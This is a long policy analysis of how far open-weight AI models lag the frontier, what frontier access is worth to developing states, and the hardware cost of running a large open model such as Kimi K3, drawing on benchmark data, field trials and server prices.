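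| Human genome | Not data already downloaded | Only for data not yet public | A free public version | A paid model with a free competitor |
| GPS | Yes, at any time | Yes, the satellite signal | Its own policy; later, rival systems | A free API |

Uranium customers and GPS users needed a continuing supply, so they remained dependent until somebody built an expensive physical alternative. PGP users needed nothing more from anyone once they had the software. Celera's customers depended on the company only for data that the public project had not yet released.

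With open weights, a government that has its own data centre is in much the same position as a PGP user. A government without enough computing power is more like a country that owns a reactor but has to buy fuel, except that whoever sells it computing power may not be the company that made the model.

Control over a continuing supply also gave customers a reason to look elsewhere. France wanted a source of enriched uranium independent of the United States well before the order books closed, and other buyers looked for new suppliers in 1974 despite a presidential assurance. To protect themselves against a cut-off, they needed an expensive plant or a second contract, whereas a state with enough computing power can download an open model for almost nothing.

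### Can four cases support a rule?

All four cases involve American suppliers, and people remember them partly because control broke down or changed. A list that started with technologies whose suppliers kept control for fifty years might support the opposite conclusion. With so few cases, it is also easy to find two questions that seem to sort them neatly.

Each case also has other explanations. The United States turned uranium customers away because its plants were full, so it might have kept more of them by building more plants sooner. The encryption rules faced pressure from judges as well as from free copies of the software. Celera's business model might have struggled even without a free competitor, because critics argued from the start that nobody should own basic information about human genes.

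The evidence is better on how suppliers lose leverage than on how often they do. Williams's study has a comparison group, but it measures research, not concessions between states. The uranium documents deal directly with concessions, and officials wrote them before they knew how the market would turn out. But those officials were arguing over who should pay for new enrichment plants, which gave some of them a reason to stress the danger of losing customers. A harder test would be a good that anyone could copy and use without help, but that a supplier still traded for lasting political commitments. None of the four cases here is an example, but they were chosen for their resemblance to AI, which makes them a poor place to look for one.

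## How far are open-weight models behind the frontier?

In early 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones on a broad index of tests. The gap was larger on tests whose questions developers could not have seen in advance, and larger still when the comparison included models that companies do not sell to everyone. The frontier keeps advancing, often several times a year.

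### Time lag and score gap

The time lag is how long an open-weight model takes to match the performance of an earlier closed model. The score gap is the difference between the best closed and best open models at one moment. A state considering an access bargain can use the lag to estimate how long it would wait for a free model as good as today's frontier, and the score gap to estimate how much capability it would lack in the meantime. But a lag can be measured only after an open model has caught up, so the next wait could be longer or shorter.

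Both measures need a scale that lasts. A benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a score, stops being useful once every leading model gets nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method is like comparing students who took different exams. It estimates a capability C for each AI model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, so that predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible:

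predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

Suppose a closed model is at 154 and an open one at 146, and α is 0.2 (an invented value). On a benchmark of difficulty 150, the closed model should score 69% and the open one 31%. On a benchmark of difficulty 130, they should score 99% and 96%. Judged only by the easier benchmark, the open model would seem to have almost caught up.

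In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months and the average score gap at about 7 points. In May 2026, it reported averages since January of four months and 8 points, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The increase is small compared with the uncertainty about individual models. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is 148 to 159, and its range for GPT-5.5 is 155 to 166.

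The gap in points and the lag in months need not agree, because the same gap takes longer to close when progress is slow. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points would take about seven months, yet the average lag was four months. One likely reason is that the frontier score jumps when a new model is released. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, which was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 five months earlier. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points but left the lag at five months.

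New open releases can shrink the gap just as suddenly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at five ECI points on 1 September. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, also estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. With that lag, closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones could. Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models, put the lag at two to five months that autumn, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*.

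It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). The paper concludes that the time halves with each era. But three eras are few, and the result depends on which closed model is chosen to mark the start of each. By the paper's own scores, DeepSeek V3 almost matched GPT-4o after about seven months in 2024, which was faster than the later catch-up with o1-preview.

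### Public and private tests

Developers can train on the questions in a public benchmark, either deliberately or because they fail to filter them out of the training data. Researchers who compared results on nine public and eight private benchmarks in 2026 found that this probably makes open models look better than they are. For each benchmark, they set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model crossed each one. The lag was almost twice as long on private benchmarks (eight to ten months) as on public ones (four to six months). They also found that the lag had grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, whereas Cloutier and colleagues found faster catch-up.

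Private benchmarks may overstate the gap. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store the data. A bug at one of these companies can make a model perform slightly worse, and evaluators may not notice. Some closed developers have also had access to material from supposedly private benchmarks, which would raise their scores.

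The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided the hosting problem when it tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. It downloaded the weights, ran them on servers it controlled and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall capability level with GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. Some of the percentage scores show how much the choice of test matters:

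| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 (on sale) | GPT-5.5 (on sale) | Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME, mathematics, public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software, public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench, software, private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench, hacking, public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on the private one. Training on public questions can't explain all of the difference between these gaps, because PortBench, the private test, is also harder and so separates strong models better. But CAISI still found a large gap on unseen software tasks without relying on an outside host. In May, CAISI placed another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier, according to Signal and Syntax.

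No average lag applies to every use, because a government ministry's work will resemble some benchmarks more than others. On a test that involves assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, open models trailed the frontier by about seven months in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### Cyber skills

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills. The four-month figure in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. CAISI also found the two models comparable in cyber skills.

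The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and none has defenders who respond to the attack. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

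AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But in April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. The July result cannot show how long open models will take to match those two models.

In October 2026, Epoch put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the frontier on a cyber-only version of its index. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports better results from Z.ai, with GLM-5.3 scoring 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. Both skills matter to a state worried about attackers, and open models still seem weaker at the second.

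### What keeps the gap open, and what closes it

Closed developers usually train with much more compute than open-weight developers, but more compute does not guarantee a better model. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about one-eleventh of its speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the index, compared with GPT-5's 150. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4, although Epoch speculatively estimates that it took more than 80 times as much compute as K2.5.

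Closed developers also have unpublished methods. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one closed developer pulls ahead with a research advance, and others then work out what it did and copy it. The long wait after o1-preview fits this account, since open developers had to learn how to train reasoning models as well as pay for the training.

Distillation can shorten that process. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Distillation requires access to the stronger model's answers, so a developer can't easily use it to copy a model that only a few approved organisations can use.

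Developers behind the frontier can also improve a model without repeating the most expensive part of its training. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text, when the developer teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

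Falling training costs help both followers and leaders. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer gets better performance from the compute it can afford. A leader with more compute can therefore keep reaching new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

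Suppose a leader uses R times as much compute as a follower, and the effective compute of each, meaning its compute adjusted for gains in efficiency, grows by a factor of g every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after ln R / ln g years. If R is 10 and efficiency gains alone triple effective compute each year, this lag is 2.1 years. If both also triple their spending on compute each year, g becomes 9 and the lag halves to about a year. In both cases, the leader continues to have ten times as much compute as the follower.

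If efficiency triples annually and spending stays flat, closing GPT-5's estimated elevenfold advantage over K2.5 would take 2.2 years. K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months. Efficiency gains of that size can't explain such a short lag, so K2.5 probably benefited from copied methods, distillation or training aimed at benchmarks. A supplier could try to slow copying and distillation with secrecy and limits on API use. If training aimed at benchmarks mattered most, the supplier has lost less of its lead than the scores imply.

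### Models on sale, restricted models and unreleased models

A promise of "frontier access" could refer to any of three groups of models. One is the models on sale to ordinary customers, which most estimates of the open-weight lag use for comparison. Another is the models that developers restrict to selected users. On ExploitBench, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below GPT-5.5, which is on sale, and 36 points below Mythos Preview, which is restricted. Researchers at Epoch put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki.

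Restricted access sometimes provides a model with fewer safeguards rather than a more capable one. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), but Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only verified organisations can use it. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with some of their safeguards switched off. An ordinary customer would get less help with hacking than those scores suggest, while someone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. For a state that wants offensive tools, the gap between open models and the models on sale may therefore be smaller than test scores suggest.

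The third frontier is models that developers have finished training but not released. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release. They also estimate that Fable was released 114 days after Mythos finished training, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. An open model that followed Fable by four months would come almost eight months after Mythos finished training, even if its developer released it as soon as it was trained. Outsiders usually cannot test unreleased models, so they cannot tell how far ahead this frontier is.

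### The leading open models of late 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was arguably the best open-weight model in November 2026. Moonshot published the weights at the start of the month (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), about two weeks after it began selling access through its API. The model builds on Kimi K3 and has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page.

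Moonshot's comparison of its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro with frontier models, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reproduces in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, shows no consistent gap. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On a scientific version of the test, it scored 38.1%, against Astra's 68.1%. K3.1 Pro came first among open models but thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which ranks models on evidence from real users' sessions, such as complaints and confirmed successes. This suggests that Moonshot's best results overstate how close the model is to the frontier in everyday use.

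Part of the gap between open-weight and frontier models in hacking ability can be a developer's choice. Moonshot deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro weaker at hacking by removing cybersecurity data from its training, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The published version solved 81% of the problems on an internal test, while an unrestricted version solved 90.5%.

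GLM-5.3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek's V4 line are also among the leaders. In Moonshot's comparison, the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat K3.1 Pro and every closed model listed on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, but scored only 15.7% on the scientific command-line test. The main European contender is Large 4, a trillion-weight model from the French company Mistral. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that it beat GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in blind coding tests and lost only to Opus 5.5. The other leaders are Chinese, so China's draft export controls of October 2026 could widen the gap with the frontier if they slow the publication of weights.

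New closed models followed within days. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Between those dates, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max, which is available only through an API, although Alibaba has published the weights of many earlier Qwen models. Less than two weeks after K3.1 Pro's weights appeared, newer versions had replaced two of the closed models Moonshot had compared it with.

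## What is frontier access worth to a state that can download a near-frontier model?

For most of the work a developing economy would give to AI today, frontier access is probably worth only a little more than a good free model. The difference could be much larger for long autonomous projects, research and computer security, where a small gain in ability can decide whether the work succeeds. There seems to be no published estimate of this difference for any country. The nearest evidence comes from what companies pay for models, field trials comparing AI with no AI, and the models developers in Africa and Southeast Asia choose.

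Estimates of what AI as a whole could add to an economy don't measure the value of frontier access, because they include all the gains a free model would deliver anyway.

### The price of a few months

Suppose a country with frontier access gains $1 billion from AI this year, and this gain grows by 30% a year purely because models improve. If free models are four months behind, a country that relies on them gets what frontier access would have given it four months earlier:

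$1 billion ÷ 1.3^(4/12) = $916 million

Frontier access is then worth $84 million a year, or about 8% of the total gain. With a lag of eight months, it is worth about $160 million.

All these figures are invented, and the assumption about growth favours the supplier, because a country's gains from AI also grow as more people learn to use it and more offices put their records into usable form. If better models account for only a quarter of the growth, the four-month lead is worth about $22 million. In the earlier worked example, the free model was worth 80 out of 100 to a state with enough compute. Here it would be worth 92 or 98, depending on the growth assumption, so the state would lose 30 through its commitments to gain only the remaining 8 or 2.

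### Good-enough tasks and threshold tasks

For many individual tasks, the value of AI does not rise smoothly with its ability, although the calculation assumes that it does. On a good-enough task, a near-frontier model already meets the user's needs, so a better model adds little. Routine translation, tutoring, office work and simple code are mostly good-enough tasks. On a threshold task, a model's output is worth little until the model reaches a certain level of ability, and a near-frontier model may fall just short.

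A model must reach a certain level of reliability to be useful for long autonomous work, because errors accumulate. Suppose a frontier model gets each step of a job right 98% of the time and a free model 95% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the job. The two are hard to tell apart on a single step, but over 20 steps the frontier model succeeds 67% of the time and the free one 36%. Over 100 steps, their success rates fall to 13% and 0.6%. Having a person check each step removes most of this difference, but the work is then no longer autonomous.

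In computer security, how good a model needs to be depends on the opponent, so a model that was good enough last year may not be this year. The gap between downloadable and frontier models is also wide in this field. In CAISI's tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 was far behind the restricted Mythos Preview at turning flaws into working attacks.

In research, the rewards go to whoever makes a discovery first, at least where patents or prestige are at stake. A country that is four months late may still benefit by buying the resulting drug or reading the paper, but it loses the income it would have earned from being first.

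Open models also become able to do tasks that once required a frontier model. Once an open model can reliably complete a 20-step job, frontier access is worth little for that job. The supplier's offer then stays valuable only if the recipient has harder jobs it wants done, and many developing economies may not have many of those yet.

### What companies pay for

The most detailed market evidence comes from Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). The paper combines models' benchmark scores with their daily usage and prices from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that companies and developers use to send requests to hundreds of open and closed models. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models.

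Open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, weighted by use, and closed ones cost $1.86. Open models averaged about 90% of the closed models' score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Yet closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. After allowing for price and benchmark scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that an open model got 63% to 88% less use than a closed one.

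In a simulation of use on OpenRouter, Nagle and Yue replaced closed models each week with open models that beat them on both price and benchmark score. Spending fell by about 70%, and benchmark scores rose by about 14% on average. They scaled this up to a total market of $35.1 billion and estimated a saving of $24.8 billion for 2025, or between $20 billion and $48 billion under other assumptions. They acknowledge that this extrapolation is weak because OpenRouter's customers may not be typical of the whole market.

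Buyers spent the $24.8 billion on closed models that scored below open ones on the tests, so it doesn't measure the value of frontier access. The 30% of spending that remains after the switch is more relevant, because it includes the spending on every closed model that no open model beat. It also includes the cost of running the open models, so buyers paid less than 30% of the total for a measurable lead in capability. They may have valued that lead at more than they paid.

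Nagle and Yue suggest several reasons why buyers pay for closed models when open ones could save them money, including legal recourse against an established company, security worries, habit and mistaken beliefs about open models. Some buyers, for example, think that using an open model exposes their data to the public. Companies also build software around the quirks of one model, and moving it costs money. Eastwood writes in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the estimated saving leaves out these switching costs. A ministry setting up its first AI system has nothing to switch from, so it would not have this reason to pay.

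Another possibility is that the closed models were better at the work buyers gave them. In one September week, Anthropic's models earned $2.7 million on OpenRouter, more than 60% of the revenue of the ten largest developers. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, was among the heavily used models that open alternatives appeared to beat. But the coding benchmark in the simulation consists of competition problems, and a model can do well on those while struggling to change a large existing program. *What comes next with open models*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that many of the most impressive frontier gains "feel totally unmeasured on public benchmarks". If so, some of the money that appeared wasted paid for success on threshold tasks.

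Use has since shifted toward open-weight models, which account for 69% of the tokens on OpenRouter in a more recent snapshot, according to Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Tunguz is an investor, and his figure measures tokens, not revenue. Buyers may have moved their low-cost, high-volume work to open models and kept paying closed developers for harder tasks. Still, a shift this large suggests that habit and switching costs explained some of the earlier loyalty to closed models.

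### Field trials in Nigeria and Kenya

Companies on OpenRouter are a poor guide to what a health ministry would gain. Four studies are a better guide. In the World Bank study *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested AI tutoring in Nigerian secondary schools. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave an AI adviser to small business owners in Kenya. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, and Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, both studied one tool used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. The 2026 study was a randomised trial.

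| Study | Model | Who took part | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Simone and colleagues | GPT-4, through Microsoft Copilot | 1,328 pupils in nine schools, 2024 | English scores rose by about 0.24 standard deviations |
| Otis and colleagues | GPT-4, through WhatsApp | 640 business owners, 2023 | No significant average effect on revenue and profit |
| Korom and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39,849 visits to 15 clinics | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors |
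| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, 2025 | No significant change in treatment failure (2.2% with AI, 2.0% without) |

Today's open models score well above GPT-4 and GPT-4o on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue found that by the summer of 2025 the open model Qwen 235B outscored GPT-4.1 on science and coding questions at about a tenth of the price, and Korom and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Another open model, Kimi K2.6, has since passed GPT-5 on Epoch's index. A free model should therefore be able to deliver the gains these studies found, although none of them tested an open model on Nigerian pupils or Kenyan patients.

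In Nigeria, pairs of pupils shared a computer for twelve 90-minute sessions after school, while a teacher kept them on task. An effect of 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) is large for an education trial, and De Simone and colleagues estimate that pupils gained as much as they normally would in one and a half to two years. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of up to 18 hours of extra supervised study. Only 64% of pupils offered the programme and 50% of the comparison group took the final test. The effect stayed positive when De Simone and colleagues allowed for the missing pupils, but the gain on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, fell from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations when they left out the largest school. Power cuts and lost connections also interrupted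 sessions, and a better model would not have prevented them.

Otis and colleagues report that the Kenyan business owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%, though the second estimate is less certain. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. A stronger model might give fewer bad suggestions, but owners would still have to judge which ones suit their business.

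Penda's tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Penda picked GPT-4o partly for its speed, which it found mattered more than the extra ability of slower reasoning models. Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenAI or Penda, say the main bottleneck in health AI is now putting models to use in clinics rather than model quality.

The randomised trial supports them up to a point. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, and the experts judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it to be unjustified. A better model could have corrected the bad alerts and perhaps caught problems that GPT-4o missed. But much of the loss the experts could see came from good advice that clinicians ignored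 or only partly followed.

Clinicians with the tool did write better treatment plans. After adjustment, Agweyu and colleagues estimated 23% lower odds of treatment failure, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. They expect newer models to do better, and they put the cost of running GPT-4o at 4 cents a patient. For a chain with 1,000 visits a day, that is about $15,000 a year. A foreign government that gave Penda the same model for free would therefore be offering very little.

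All of these studies compared AI with no AI, so none measures the value of the last few months of progress. A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to an open model or a frontier one. Penda could set this up fairly easily because its tool works with any general model, but the trial would need a great many patients. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and the difference between two good models is likely to be smaller than the difference between a model and no model.

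### What developers choose in Africa and Indonesia

Developers in poorer countries already choose between frontier and near-frontier models, often on price. Christian Guntur Lebang, of the Jakarta think tank Lab45, told The Wire China that Indonesian developers consider Anthropic's Claude the better model but "will always pick the cheapest one".

Developers' choice of free models over Claude is weaker evidence against access bargains than it seems. A developer with little money may turn down a model that would be worth more than its price in the long run. If a benefit guarantee made Claude free as well, the same developers would presumably take it. Their choices show only that the gain from a better model is too small to justify today's prices on their budgets.

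*China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) argues that in Africa, too, a model's rank matters less than its cost, access and fit. The makers of Sunflower, a multilingual model from Uganda, built it on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 and used Google's open-weight Gemma family for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train, need less compute to run and fit on a phone. Developers can also train them for speech, which helps people who cannot read well. A model that leads a graduate-level science benchmark would not meet those needs unless it came in a similar form.

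Alteredverse, a Singapore company that builds virtual worlds, uses both closed and open-weight models. Its engineers prefer Claude Code for writing software, but use Qwen for the characters that customers talk to because they think it gives them more personality. One company proves little, but this is consistent with the idea that a model needs a minimum level of capability to be useful for complex software, and mostly doesn't for conversation.

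A near-frontier model may not be good enough for translation and tutoring in languages with little training data. A model that writes excellent English may make serious mistakes in a language that was rare in its training data, and a modest improvement could then make an unusable public service usable. The lag of about four months comes from broad tests, which are a poor guide to performance in such languages. A frontier model may have learned more of them because it is larger and was trained on more text. But a local team can train an open model further on its own recordings and documents, as Sunflower's makers did and as AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, has done for Southeast Asian languages. Neither example includes a comparison with a frontier model, so it is unclear which advantage is larger.

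### Could a small lead compound?

The counterargument is that being a few months behind may matter much more over twenty years than over one. A software company in Nairobi that bids for foreign contracts competes with companies that use the best model available. If clients always choose the best bid, it could lose a contract over a slight disadvantage, along with the experience that would have helped it win the next one. Researchers who fall behind could lose funding and colleagues to better-equipped laboratories. A country that suffers a serious cyberattack while it waits for open-weight models to catch up can't undo the damage by downloading them later.

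The loss compounds only if being behind this year leaves the country further behind next year. A country that is always four months late reaches every level that the leaders reach, and its income grows at the same rate. But if doing without frontier access lowered annual growth by 0.1 percentage points, income would be about 2% lower after twenty years. In an economy that would otherwise have reached $100 billion, that is $2 billion a year, more than twenty times the $84 million in the earlier calculation. There seems to be no estimate of the actual effect on growth, which could be zero, 0.1 points or more.

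The field trials give the compounding argument some support. The Kenyan owners who may have gained were already doing well, and the Nigerian programme helped stronger pupils more. A small group of capable companies and researchers might gain a lot from a better model even if the average user gains nothing. Those companies are also the most likely to export.

But those companies can often buy frontier access themselves, as Alteredverse does. A state agreement would give them a lower price or protection against being cut off. Faster AI research is also a weak reason for most countries to sign, because they have no frontier programme to speed up. Interconnects expects a few frontier developers to become extremely valuable businesses, but the companies around open models to capture more value in total. This is a forecast of company revenue and doesn't specify which countries would receive it.

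The security case for frontier access is harder to dismiss. A bank or power company that needs the strongest defensive model cannot always buy it, because developers restrict some of the most capable models to selected users. An attacker needs to succeed only once, so even a short lag behind the frontier could be damaging. The damage would depend on how often attackers with frontier tools targeted the country during the lag, and on how many of those attacks a better model would stop.

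## What does it take to run a model whose weights are free?

Running one of the largest open-weight models takes steady electricity, skilled engineers, and at least one server with eight advanced AI chips, which costs $400,000 or more. A government can avoid much of this by paying a company to host the model or by choosing a smaller one. Hardware is therefore a modest obstacle for one ministry, but a large one for a poor country that wants to serve its whole population from its own machines.

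### Fitting the model into memory

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 and later developed into K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, each:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill ten of these chips. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the actual download is larger, at 1.56 terabytes. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists several parts of the model that Moonshot keeps at higher precision, which helps explain the difference. The larger file needs twelve chips, and H200 servers hold eight each, so a buyer needs two servers. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set-up guide from the makers of a free program for running models, recommends the same arrangement. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, however, lists 32 H200s for one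 running copy.

A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips has 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold Kimi K3. But vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) warns that the model "can barely fit", because users' requests need memory too. Each chip holds about 195 gigabytes of weights and has 93 left. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), each request takes up 54 megabytes plus 27 kilobytes per token of text. In the simplest arrangement, it takes up that much on each of the eight chips. A request with 100,000 tokens, roughly a long book, then uses about 2.75 gigabytes per chip. The server could handle at most 33 of these at once, and fewer in practice because the software also needs memory.

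K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning nearly all its layers contain many small networks called experts. For each token, a component called a router picks 16 of a layer's 896 experts. The model therefore uses only 104 billion of its weights per token, less than 4% of the total, and does correspondingly less arithmetic. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a smaller model that limits computation the same way, by picking eight of 384 experts.

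The server still needs memory for every expert, because the next token may require different ones. Even in four-bit form, the weights for one token take up at least 52 gigabytes. Eight B300 chips can read that much from their own memory in about a thousandth of a second. A storage drive that reads 10 gigabytes a second would take about five seconds, so the user would wait that long for each word or part of a word.

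Once a chip has read an expert's weights, it can apply them to many users' tokens together, so busy installations are far more efficient. vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 chips, or about seven per chip. LMSYS reached 2,633 tokens a second per chip, using separate machines to read prompts and write answers. The two tests differ in other ways, but much of the gap comes from sharing each read of the weights among many users. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more chips, so a government that buys the smallest workable set-up will probably pay more per answer than a large host.

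### The cost for a ministry and for a country

Suppose a ministry has 5,000 staff who each make 20 requests a day, with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. That is 100,000 requests and 300 million tokens a day. If they all arrive within eight working hours, the ministry needs to process about 10,400 tokens a second. At LMSYS's rate, one eight-chip server would process about 21,000 tokens a second. Each server in a small installation might process a quarter of that, in which case the ministry would need two.

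Prices for these servers vary widely. Exxact, an American seller, has listed one with eight B300s at $413,237, while Servermall's *NVIDIA DGX B300* gives €1,161,141 before tax for Nvidia's own version. NVIDIA puts the power consumption of that version at 14.5 kilowatts:

2 servers × 14.5 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 254,000 kWh a year

Cooling and power losses might add another 50% to electricity use. At an assumed $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the yearly electricity bill is about $57,000. The table spreads Exxact's price over four years and compares buying with two kinds of renting. DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)* lists a whole server from $40,228 a month. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The table assumes 250 working days a year.

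| How the ministry runs K3 | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Buys two servers at the lower price | About $264,000, including electricity |
| Rents two servers | About $965,000 |
| Pays Moonshot or another host by the token | About $525,000 |

Buying servers looks cheapest only if staff costs are left out. Hiring three engineers at $50,000 each would raise the yearly cost from $264,000 to $414,000. At Servermall's higher price, the hardware alone would cost about €580,000 a year, and paying a host by the token would probably be cheaper. A host is also cheaper when use is low. At 10,000 requests a day, the ministry would pay a host $52,500 a year, while even one server would cost about $132,000. At the lower hardware price and without staff costs, buying a single server becomes cheaper than using a host at about 25,000 requests a day.

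Most national governments could afford any of these options for one ministry. But a public service used by one in ten people in a country of 20 million, each making 20 requests a day, would handle 400 times the ministry's load. If those requests also arrive within eight hours, the service would need 800 servers at the ministry's efficiency, or about 200 at LMSYS's full rate. At Exxact's price, the servers would cost between $83 million and $331 million. They would draw between 2.9 and 11.6 megawatts, not counting cooling.

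### Reasoning and agents

These calculations assume short answers, but K3 always writes out its reasoning before it answers, by default at maximum effort. The user pays for the reasoning as output. If the reasoning lengthens the output from 1,000 tokens to 10,000, the price of a request rises from about 2 cents to 16 cents. The ministry would also have four times as many tokens to process, so it would need eight servers instead of two.

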